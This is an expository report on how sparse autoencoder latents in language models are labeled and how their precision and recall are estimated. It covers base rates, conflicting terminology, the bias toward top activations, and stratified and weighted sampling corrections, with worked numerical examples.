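# Sampling and base rates in estimating the precision and recall of sparse autoencoder latents

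## What precision and recall mean for a latent

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), the language model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The autoencoder converts this list into a far longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original list from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of the longer list is a latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with about 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on each token.

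Many latents respond to one recognisable thing. One latent in that autoencoder is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages. A label is a short description of the concept that a latent supposedly detects, and the obvious label for this one is "Golden Gate Bridge". Nobody can write millions of labels by hand, so a language model usually reads a handful of texts on which the latent is active and proposes a phrase. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for individual latents, shows labels from two language models for one latent of the small model GPT-2: "words related to the Arabic language" and "references to the Arabic language".

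A latent's label can be wrong in two ways. The latent may be active on text that doesn't contain the concept, or it may stay at zero on text that does. Precision is the share of the latent's active texts that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the texts containing the concept on which the latent is active. You can infer little about recall from high precision. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for harmful requests. Every text that activates it may be a harmful request, while many other harmful requests leave it at zero.

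Counting false positives and false negatives requires a yes-or-no answer, but an activation is a number. Latents are therefore usually counted as "on" when their activation exceeds a threshold, most often zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, score latents this way on synthetic data, which they generated from known concepts. Real text also requires choosing a unit to count. Activations belong to single tokens, but a concept usually takes several tokens to express, so the natural unit is a context, a piece of text typically a few dozen tokens long. A context is active if the latent exceeds the threshold on at least one of its tokens, or equivalently, if its highest activation in the context exceeds the threshold.

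### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, a latent is labeled "lighthouses" and the corpus has 10,000,000 contexts, 1,000 of which contain the concept. The latent is active on 2,000 contexts, and 600 of those contain the concept. That leaves 400 contexts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent, 1,400 that activate it without containing the concept, and 9,997,600 that do neither.

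| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| **Inactive** | 400 | 9,997,600 | 9,998,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Four rates come out of the table:

- firing rate = P(active) = 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.02%
- prevalence, or base rate = P(concept) = 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01%
- precision = P(concept | active) = 600 / 2,000 = 30%
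- recall = P(active | concept) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

The 400 contexts in the lower left cell, which contain the concept but leave the latent inactive, are the missed instances.

Precision and recall divide the same 600 contexts by different totals, so precision × firing rate = recall × prevalence. Both products equal 0.006% here. Measuring the firing rate only requires running the model over the corpus and counting, but measuring prevalence requires someone to read text and decide whether the concept is there.

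That difference matters for what each estimate requires. Precision lives entirely in the top row. A researcher can collect the 2,000 active contexts, read some of them and never look at anything else. Recall needs the top row and also the rate at which the concept turns up among the 9,998,000 inactive contexts. Write f for the firing rate and m for that rate:

recall = (precision × f) / (precision × f + m × (1 − f))

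In the example, m is 400 / 9,998,000, or about 1 in 25,000. If m were 1 in 12,500, there would be 800 missed instances and recall would drop from 60% to 43%, while precision would stay at 30%. Nothing in the active contexts would reveal the change, and missed instances this rare are hard to count.

Accuracy, the share of all contexts on which latent and concept agree, is useless at these rates. The lighthouse latent agrees with the concept on 99.98% of contexts, but a latent that never fired would agree on 99.99%. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that accuracy often fails to penalise labels that are plainly too broad or too narrow, because inputs with neither the concept nor an activation dominate the score.

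Their toy example also shows why one of the two rates is not enough. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the first three. With the label "pet", precision and recall are both 100%. With "animal", precision is still 100%, but recall falls to 50%. With "dog", recall is 100% and precision is 67%. The neuron's activations are the same in all three cases, so precision and recall describe a latent together with its label, and a low value may be due to either one.

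Low recall can also occur when several latents share a concept. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. It is active on seven of ten such words, so its recall is 70%, and two narrower latents are active on the other three ("short", "small" and "sound"). The label fits the first latent well enough, but the other two cover part of the concept, an effect known as feature absorption. When several latents will represent one concept together, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) recommends a score that favours precision, because no single latent then needs high recall.

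### The reversed names

Some of the literature swaps the two terms, since their meanings depend on what is treated as the prediction and what as the truth. Above, the latent is the predictor and the presence of the concept is the truth. One can also use the label to predict when the latent will be active, and treat the actual activations as the truth. This swaps false alarms with misses, and therefore precision with recall.

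Oikarinen and colleagues call these two views "classification" (the latent predicts the concept) and "simulation" (the label predicts the latent). They adopt simulation, so in their formulas P(concept | active) is recall and P(active | concept) is precision. They say the choice is arbitrary and has led to conflicting definitions in the field.

The same reversal appears in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-4's labels for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons on sentences assembled for the purpose. They reported an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. If the neuron's activation is treated as the predictor instead, the recall is 0.64 and the precision is 0.50.

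Misreading the terms "precision" and "recall" can reverse a conclusion. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn that overly broad labels have good recall but poor precision, and that precision is "extremely expensive to evaluate". Their example is a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", with a label that covers every "stop". All the active contexts contain "stop", so P(concept | active) is high, but most occurrences of "stop" leave the unit inactive, so P(active | concept) is low. They call this second quantity precision, while the classification view calls it recall.

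Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) still use the terms this way in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They write that automatic labelling systematically produces descriptions with high recall but low precision. They imagine a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", but whose label mentions only "Tom". Again, the label fits the contexts where the latent is active, but it also covers instances of "Tom" where the latent is inactive.

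Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic use a third set of terms. They write "specificity" for the requirement that the concept be reliably present when the latent is active, which corresponds to P(concept | active). In medical statistics, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent in this example is the share of concept-free contexts in which the latent is inactive, which is 9,997,600 / 9,999,000, or 99.986%. A latent can therefore have a specificity of 30% in Anthropic's sense and nearly 100% in the medical sense. Both use "sensitivity" for P(active | concept).

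| Quantity | Example | Latent as predictor | Label as predictor | Anthropic | Medical statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept given active) | 30% | precision | recall | specificity | positive predictive value |
| P(active given concept) | 60% | recall | precision | sensitivity | sensitivity |
| P(inactive given no concept) | 99.986% | – | – | – | specificity |

From here on, precision means P(concept | active) and recall means P(active | concept), whatever word a source used.

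### Relative to what

Even with its label fixed, a latent's precision and recall depend on the corpus, the length of the contexts, the threshold and the judge. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a context contains the concept.

The corpus affects precision partly through prevalence. Suppose lighthouses were ten times as common, as they might be in a collection of travel writing, and the latent still fired on 60% of them and on the same small fraction of other contexts. It would then be active on 6,000 contexts with lighthouses and about 1,400 without, so its precision would be 81% instead of 30%.

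A latent's behaviour can also change from corpus to corpus. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B latents whose labels describe a meaning and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These latents failed to activate on Serbian translations of the same sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings. Karne checks only the final token of each sentence, so a latent active only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss, and the absolute miss rates would differ under the any-token rule. Even so, the comparison shows that recall measured on English text need not hold for Serbian.

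Automatic scores for labels also vary with the corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to sort sequences into activating and non-activating ones from the label alone, for latents of two models on four corpora. Stable differences between latents accounted for 15% of the variation in scores for one model and 41% for the other. Some of the remainder may be real specialisation, since a latent can behave one way on encyclopedia articles and another on code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a weak explanation because both are general collections of web text.

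Context length varies between studies. Van der Ben and colleagues use 32 tokens, Gao and colleagues use 64, the Neuronpedia page uses 128, and Dugan and colleagues use whole documents. A longer context is more likely to contain the concept and to activate the latent, so prevalence and firing rate both rise. Accidental agreement also becomes more likely. If a long document mentions a lighthouse in its first paragraph and a lighthouse latent activates only on a foghorn in its last, the document still counts as a true positive.

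Shortening a text can stop a latent from activating, because activations depend on earlier tokens. Tian and colleagues found active examples in sequences of 128 tokens and trimmed them to ten tokens on either side of the active one. Many latents then failed to activate on their own examples. The study kept only latents that still activated after trimming at least 90% of the time and had at least 15 active examples in 2 million tokens. These rules excluded 35% of latents on average in the smaller autoencoders and 79% in one with about a million latents. The figures do not separate latents excluded because of trimming from those excluded because they were rarely active.

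Raising the threshold moves contexts from the active row to the inactive one, so recall can only fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, since weak activations tend to be less on-topic, and Templeton and colleagues report that setting them to zero can improve specificity. Even with a threshold of zero, which latents count as active depends on the autoencoder's design. The autoencoders of Gao and colleagues keep a fixed number of the largest latents at each token and set the rest to zero, so whether a latent is active depends on how large the others are. Those in Karne's study have a learned cutoff for each latent.

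Oikarinen and colleagues instead count a fixed share of inputs with the highest activations as active and tune that share on a validation set. The tuning is essential for rare concepts. With a share of 5%, the lighthouse latent would have 500,000 active contexts, and its precision would be 0.2% even if they included all 1,000 lighthouses.

Precision and recall also depend on how the judge decides whether a concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations of each latent they examined against a written rubric. The rubric matters a lot for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because its weaker activations include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a lenient prompt, which counts a concept as present if the text has the property "or is related to the feature's concept". A passage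 about a foghorn might well then count as containing lighthouses. Precision would go up, because some of the 1,400 false alarms would become correct. Recall could easily go down, because every passage about foghorns where the latent is inactive would become a missed instance.

Human judges face the same problem. Tian and colleagues showed annotators texts that had activated a latent, next to other examples for the same latent, and asked how similar they were. The annotators rated 83% of the texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 96% either "indistinguishable" or "closely related". The wording of the label often causes the problem. To test the label "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues first had to decide whether it included 2000 and 2003.

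## Why the strongest activations overstate precision

To find out what a latent detects, researchers usually start with the texts on which it is most active. We can sort the lighthouse latent's 2,000 active contexts by their highest activation and split them into ten groups of 200. Suppose every context in the strongest group contains a lighthouse, and the share falls to 1% in the weakest. The last two columns of the table give precision and recall for a threshold that keeps that row's group and all stronger groups.

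| Tenth of active contexts | Contexts with the concept, of 200 | Share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 200 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 160 | 80% | 90% | 36% |
| 3 | 100 | 50% | 77% | 46% |
| 4 | 60 | 30% | 65% | 52% |
| 5 | 40 | 20% | 56% | 56% |
| 6 | 20 | 10% | 48% | 58% |
| 7 | 10 | 5% | 42% | 59% |
| 8 | 6 | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| 9 | 2 | 1% | 33% | 60% |
| 10 (weakest) | 2 | 1% | 30% | 60% |

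The second column adds up to 600, so precision over all 2,000 active contexts is still 30%. But the top 20 examples all contain lighthouses, so they give an estimate of 100%. The top 200 also give 100%, and the top 400 give 90%. A random sample of 20 active contexts would include about six with lighthouses. Taking a larger sample of the strongest activations narrows the error bars but doesn't remove the bias.

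### Why the share falls

A latent's activation measures how closely the input matches the latent. In the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, it is a weighted sum of the language model's activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. For a lighthouse latent, a passage about a lighthouse produces a large sum. A passage about a harbour or a foghorn has some things in common with it and may produce a small one, as an unrelated passage occasionally will.

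Such accidents are individually unlikely, but the corpus has 9,999 contexts without a lighthouse for every one with a lighthouse. Bayes' rule shows how much that matters. For activations in a given range of strength s:

P(concept | s) / P(no concept | s) = [P(s | concept) / P(s | no concept)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

The fifth tenth holds 40 of the 1,000 lighthouse contexts, or 4%, and 160 of the 9,999,000 others, or 0.0016%. A lighthouse context is therefore about 2,500 times as likely as any other to produce an activation of that strength, but four out of five contexts in that tenth have no lighthouse. The ratio has to reach 9,999 before half the contexts in a tenth contain a lighthouse, as it does in the third tenth. In the weakest tenth the ratio is about 100, so a weak activation is evidence for the concept, but not nearly enough to make up for how rare the concept is.

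Experiments on real latents also show a decline at weaker activations, but not a collapse. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to pick out the one text that left a latent inactive from a set of five short texts, where the other four activated it at similar strength. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Over 56 latents of a small language model, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the four active texts came from the strongest activations. Accuracy was lowest for the weakest activations but stayed well above chance. Bad labels can't explain the decline, because the test used no labels. The percentages are not precisions, though, because the test used four active texts for every inactive one, a very different ratio from that in a corpus.

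In a second version, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of its activations. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, the odd one out could be found only by guessing. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. A plausible explanation is that the strong examples share a theme that the weak one lacks, while the weak examples share no theme that would make a strong one stand out. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be simple on-off detectors of a single concept.

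Ordinary neurons in language models behave similarly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of a neuron's activations, with the least overlap in the neurons that matter most to those concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that share a neuron, so this is only suggestive evidence about latents.

### Labels that come from the strongest examples

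The label itself is often based on a latent's strongest examples, so it will nearly always fit when checked against strong examples. Holding out some of them for the check avoids testing the label on the examples used to write it, but leads to the same overestimate of precision because the held-out examples also have strong activations.

Some of the lighthouse latent's low precision may therefore come from a label that is too narrow. A labeller who saw a random 20 of its active contexts would find about six lighthouses, and perhaps several harbours, buoys and foghorns. "Coastal navigation" might be a better label, since it would fit more of the 2,000 contexts.

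Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 500 latents. A language model wrote some labels from the strongest examples and others from examples across the whole range. A second model then used each label to sort 100 inactive contexts and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activations. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise and better at ruling out inactive contexts, but they missed more of the active ones, especially among the weak activations, and were less accurate on average. The researchers note that scoring only the strongest examples would have hidden this, which they describe as a problem with the way the field evaluates labels. Their remedy is to draw examples from the whole range, but the resulting labels were sometimes too broad to be informative.

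Human studies of neurons in image models have the same weakness. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) report that raters usually see a neuron's most activating images and judge whether a description matches them. They object that this leaves out the lower activations and measures only what they call "recall", which this report calls precision. Such studies therefore measure precision only among the strongest activations, where it is highest. The detection test of van der Ben and colleagues (2026) still uses a latent's top-activating sequences as positive examples.

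### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described this problem before sparse autoencoders were used on language models. The paper studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of particular songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the other two lists would have contradicted that label.

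Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random or contained a neuron's top sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the four datasets in the study, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

As a control, the researchers also collected the top ten sentences along each of 33 random directions in BERT's activation space. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to mean anything, but both annotators found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets. A shared theme among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents that theme, or any single theme.

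Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one dataset to the next. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme ones in any direction are often neighbours with something in common. And annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed outliers, even though the most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top-ten places on that dataset.

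"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" mainly recommends testing on several datasets. That would have caught the mistake about neuron 221, but it might not catch the mistake about the lighthouse latent, because the latent's 20 strongest activations could all be on lighthouses in every corpus. Only the weaker activations would reveal that mistake. The illusion is probably milder for latents than for BERT's neurons, because much of the theme was still present at weak activations in Paulo and Belrose's test.

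Gao and colleagues cite the BERT study when they warn of an "illusion" of interpretability in sparse autoencoders, but they are concerned with overly broad labels, like the one that covers every "stop". Such a label can mislead someone who looks at random active examples as easily as someone who looks at the top ones. It can lead them to miss low recall, rather than the low precision that the lighthouse label conceals.

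### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured the decline directly for four latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. The proposed labels were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. The report illustrates each with examples from its 20 most activating texts. The team then drew about 1,000 nonzero activations of each latent from the autoencoder's training data and had Claude 3 Opus score how well the label fitted each one, from 0 to 3:

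- 3: the label cleanly identifies the text at which the latent is active
- 2: it is loosely related to that text, or related to the context close by
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the context
- 0: it is irrelevant to the whole context

They also checked a number of the scores by hand.

The strongest activations all fitted the labels very well, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. For the bridge latent, nearly all the strongest activations were references to the bridge, and the other landmarks appeared among the weaker ones. Weak activations of the transit latent included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use, which are only distantly related to railway tunnels.

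Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
- A latent may be strongly active on central examples of its concept and weakly active on related ideas, as the San Francisco landmarks suggest.
- The autoencoder may not separate concepts cleanly, or concepts may interfere with each other because their directions in the model are not exactly perpendicular.
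- The label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations.

If activation strength represents confidence, a threshold is the natural way to turn it into a yes-or-no answer. But if the label is wrong, it needs rewriting, because a threshold would only hide the problem.

The team chose the four latents because their concepts were easy to recognise, and says they aren't representative. It also scored randomly chosen latents with the same rubric and found them significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons. That comparison favours sparse autoencoders but doesn't measure how precise a typical latent is.

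The published graphs show how the scores are distributed at each level of activation. Precision also depends on how many activations there are at each level, and most of them are weak. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique that appeared online soon after the report, noted that Claude 3 Opus rated the bridge latent's median activation irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge. The name fits only very high activations, which the critic estimated were less than a tenth of the total. The critic compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate only in extreme cases.

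The critic read the figure of a tenth off the graph by eye, and it counts activations at single tokens instead of contexts, so it doesn't estimate precision as the term is used here. The point about the median is more solid. If the median score is 0, at most half of the activations scored 1 or higher, so precision per activation is at most about 50% under the most lenient reading of the rubric and lower under any stricter one.

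According to the critique, Anthropic's presentation kept the weak activations out of sight. Besides naming latents after their top examples, the report showed further examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, with no indication of how few activations the upper intervals contain. The critic suggested printing that share next to each interval, for instance "0.4% of activations". (How to sample the active contexts is a subject of its own.)

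### Cutting off the weak activations

Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned about the low scores. They expect very weak activations to mean little and argue that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They add that rounding weak activations down to zero does not make the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

For the lighthouse latent, a moderate cut-off improves precision with little loss of recall. Dropping the weaker half of the active contexts raises precision from 30% to 56% and lowers recall only from 60% to 56%, since that half contains just 40 lighthouses. Higher cut-offs reduce recall much more. Keeping the top two tenths gives 90% precision and 36% recall, and keeping only the top tenth gives 100% precision and 20% recall. No threshold gets recall above 60%, because 400 of the lighthouse contexts don't activate the latent at all.

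How much the lost recall matters depends on what the latent is for. The critic imagines using Anthropic's "code error" latent as an alarm that shuts an AI system down. Because the latent also activates on many things that aren't code errors, the alarm would go off too often. A higher threshold would fix that but miss some real errors. Someone who only wants a rough idea of what a model represents can tolerate much lower recall.

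In a comment under the critique, a former co-author of the critic's agreed that a latent shouldn't be named after its maximum, but argued that strength still matters, because removing small activations harms the model's next-token predictions less than removing large ones. The commenter suggested weighting precision by activation, which means dividing the sum of the activations that fit the label by the sum of all activations. Suppose the average activation in the lighthouse latent's ten groups is 10, 5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The strongest tenth then has 40% of the total activation, and the weighted precision is about 66% instead of 30%. Both figures are correct. The weighted one measures how much of the latent's total activation fits the label, and the unweighted one measures how often the label fits when the latent is active.

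Weighting makes sense to the extent that larger activations have larger effects, and Anthropic's own data give some reason for caution. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how the model's answer changed. The correlation between a latent's activation and its effect was only 0.12. On the prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activation. These figures don't refute the argument for a cut-off, because they compare different latents and the argument is about strong and weak activations of the same latent, but they show that a small activation can matter.

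The other objection to a cut-off is that the model may be using the weak activations for something else. The commenter imagines a later latent that adds the bridge latent to one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge latent's strong activations will understand the later latent only in those cases. A concept such as deception might even be spread over the weak activations of several latents with unrelated labels, and a cut-off would hide it.

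The commenter also mentions evidence against this worry. When Anthropic forced the code-error latent to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude predicted what the program would have produced without the bug. This effect matched the latent's label, with no sign that the intervention had disrupted unrelated computation. But the experiment covers only one latent, and forcing it far below zero doesn't test what its ordinary weak activations do.

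The critic conceded that it might be useful to ignore every activation below about half of a latent's maximum, because the remaining activations would be easier to trust. But nobody in the exchange could say how many tokens would still have an active latent. If few did, the labels would be accurate but would describe very little of the text.

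## How the choice of active examples changes the precision estimate

The obvious remedy for sampling only the top examples is to draw active contexts from the whole range of activations, but the precision estimate then depends on how they are drawn. With the same 2,000 active contexts and the same judge, the share of lighthouses in the sample can range from 30% to 80%.

| How the researcher draws active contexts | What the plain share estimates | Lighthouse latent |
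|---|---|---|
| At random from the corpus, keeping the active ones | precision | 30% |
| At random from the active contexts | precision | 30% |
| At random from the active tokens | precision weighted by active tokens per context | 56% |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | precision | 30% |
| Equal numbers from each equal-width interval of activation | average of the intervals' precisions | 80% |
| In proportion to activation | precision weighted by activation | 55% |
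| Half strongest, half at random | nothing in particular | 65% |

Most of the incorrect precision estimates accurately measure some other quantity, and a researcher who knows each context's chance of selection can convert them to the correct figure of 30%.

### Random draws

A random draw from the whole corpus needs no correction, but it contains few active examples. The lighthouse latent is active on 0.02% of contexts, so a draw of 10,000 contexts contains about 2 active ones on average, and about one in seven draws of that size contains none. Collecting 100 active contexts would take a draw of about 500,000.

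To avoid reading all of those, the researcher can have a program run the language model over the corpus and list the contexts that activate the latent, then pick at random from the list. This estimates the same 30%, and every context the judge reads contributes to the estimate.

The number of active examples available for a latent depends on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text for autoencoders with 131,000 latents per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 30% of a layer's latents were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data, the figures were 15% and 1%. Ten million tokens make about 312,000 contexts of 32 tokens, and the lighthouse latent would be active on about 60 of them. Studies often drop latents with too few examples, so their averages describe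 the more active ones.

The list should also consist of contexts, not tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that a significant number of latents are active on several tokens of the same context. If a researcher picks an active token at random and shows the judge the text around it, a context with three active tokens is three times as likely to be picked as a context with one. Suppose the lighthouse contexts have three active tokens on average and the other active contexts have one. Then 1,800 of the 3,200 active tokens are in lighthouse contexts, and the estimated precision would be about 56%.

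### Equal counts and equal widths

A quantile-stratified sample includes both strong and weak activations. The researcher sorts the active contexts by their highest activation, cuts the list into equal-sized slices and draws the same number from each. Drawing ten contexts from each tenth of the lighthouse latent's list would give about 30 lighthouses in 100 contexts. A random draw would give the same estimate on average, but the stratified sample has less than half the variance because its mix of strong and weak contexts is not left to chance.

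Another option is to divide the range of activations, instead of the list, into equal parts. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Sonnet displayed examples this way. Say the lighthouse latent's strongest activation is 18. Five equal intervals then hold very different numbers of contexts:

| Activation | Active contexts | With the concept | Share (p) | Weight (W) | W × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 to 18 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1% | 1% |
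| 10.8 to 14.4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 7.2 to 10.8 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 3.6 to 7.2 | 240 | 200 | 83% | 12% | 10% |
| 0 to 3.6 | 1,600 | 240 | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| **All** | **2,000** | **600** | | **100%** | **30%** |

A researcher who draws 20 contexts from each interval and pools them gets the plain average of the p column, 80%. The 20 strongest contexts then have as much influence on the result as the 1,600 weakest.

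The correction is to weight each interval by its share of the active contexts. Statisticians call such slices strata. If stratum h holds N_h of the N active contexts, and a share p_h of them contain the concept, then

precision = Σ W_h × p_h, where W_h = N_h / N

The researcher knows every W_h from the list and estimates every p_h from the sample. Equivalently, each sampled context has a sampling weight equal to the number of contexts it represents. With 20 contexts from each interval, the weights are 1, 2, 5, 12 and 80. The weighted estimate is right on average but noisy, because each lighthouse context sampled from the weakest interval moves it by four percentage points.

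With ten slices of equal count, every W_h is one tenth, so the weighted and plain averages are the same if the researcher samples equally from every slice. A practical advantage of quantiles is that someone who forgets the weights then still gets the right answer. A researcher who takes extra examples from the top tenth, perhaps to have some clear cases to show, needs the weights.

Another problem with equal-width intervals is that their edges depend on the single strongest activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) make this criticism of scoring methods that ask a judge to predict activations on a scale set by the latent's maximum, because one outlier squeezes very different activations into the same bin. An outlier can also distort a precision estimate. Adding one garbled web page with an activation of 36 to the lighthouse corpus leaves 1, 0, 20, 140 and 1,840 contexts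 in the five intervals. The plain average over the four occupied intervals is then 56% if the garbled page has no lighthouse and 81% if it does. In the weighted average, the page has almost no effect.

### Draws in proportion to activation

A context can also have a chance of selection proportional to its activation, so that one at 10 is ten times as likely to turn up as one at 1. Write a for a context's activation and y for the judge's verdict, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The plain share of lighthouses in such a sample estimates

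Σ (a × y) / Σ a

with both sums over all active contexts. This is the activation-weighted precision that a commenter proposed for Anthropic's latents. If every context in the table sits at the midpoint of its interval, the lighthouses account for 3,240 of 5,904 units of activation, or 55%.

The same latent's weighted precision was 66% when calculated from the average activation of each tenth. The estimate from midpoints differs because the 1,600 weakest contexts have an average activation of 1.25, well below the midpoint of 1.8, and the lighthouse contexts among them are mostly at the stronger end. This problem doesn't arise with real data, because the program records every activation.

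To get back to ordinary precision, the researcher divides each sampled context's contribution by its activation:

precision ≈ Σ (y / a) / Σ (1 / a)

Here the sums cover only the sampled contexts. A context with an activation of 0.3 counts 60 times as much as one with an activation of 18. Weak contexts rarely appear in this kind of sample but count heavily when they do, so the corrected estimate varies widely from sample to sample. Sampling uniformly or by quantile from the start is a better way to estimate ordinary precision.

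Weighted precision is the right target when latents are credited in proportion to how much they add to the autoencoder's reconstruction, because each latent adds a fixed direction multiplied by its activation. If the latent is instead used to trigger an alarm whenever it is active, each active context should count once, since a false alarm at activation 0.5 wastes as much time as one at 15.

Published benchmarks mix different ways of choosing active examples. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, a language model writes a label for a latent from the sequences that activate it most strongly, plus some drawn in proportion to activation. A judge then reads the label and predicts which of 14 further sequences activate the latent. Two of the 14 are among the strongest, two are drawn in proportion to activation, and ten are random.

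*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which applies the benchmark to 90 autoencoders, describes how the benchmark selects active examples. The program takes the 12 strongest examples, then draws 7 weaker ones in proportion to activation. It uses some examples from each group to write the label and the rest for scoring. It counts a latent as active only when its activation exceeds 1% of its maximum. For the lighthouse latent, on average about 80% of the four active test sequences would contain lighthouses, compared with 30% of all active contexts.

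The choice of active examples can change how autoencoders rank if label accuracy falls faster at weak activations for some than for others, and there is evidence that such differences exist. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared autoencoders with transcoders, which learn to predict a model component's output from its input. They wrote labels from four examples in each of ten activation quantiles and tested them on five more from each, along with 50 inactive contexts. Label accuracy fell at weaker activations for both, but more slowly for transcoders. A test using mostly strong activations would therefore have understated the difference.

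Mixing the strongest examples with random ones is an older practice that arose because a test called simulation is expensive. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the latent's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues note that oversampling the strongest examples introduces bias, but that researchers accept it to reduce variance when they can afford only a few examples. In their own detection test, the model judges only whether a whole context fits the label. They estimate that detection costs $588 per 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B and 100 contexts per latent, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Because detection costs so much less, researchers who use it have little reason to accept the bias.

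### Labels written from different samples

The same choice comes up when a language model writes the label, and there it's less clear that the whole range is best. Labels from the strongest examples tend to miss weak activations, as Paulo and colleagues showed with their test on more than 500 latents. In each version, the labeller saw 40 examples of 32 tokens: the strongest ones, a random draw from the active ones, or equal numbers from each quantile. The median scores were close together:

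| Examples shown to the labeller | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers per quantile | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In fuzzing, the judge sees contexts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens fit the label. The embedding score replaces the judge with a small model that rates how similar each context is to the label. Labels from the strongest examples score best only on this measure, possibly because a short, specific phrase makes a better search query.

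Differences of two to four points are small compared with the differences between latents. With random examples, the middle half of the latents had detection scores between 0.62 and 0.84. The median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, then fell to 0.73 with 60.

The scores by tenth are more informative about precision. The judge's accuracy on the active contexts in one tenth is p_h, the share of them that it judges to fit the label. Since the test set has ten active contexts from every tenth, the plain average over all 100 estimates the latent's precision under that label. Accuracy fell towards the weakest tenths for all three kinds of label. It fell most for labels made from the strongest examples and was nearly the same for the other two kinds.

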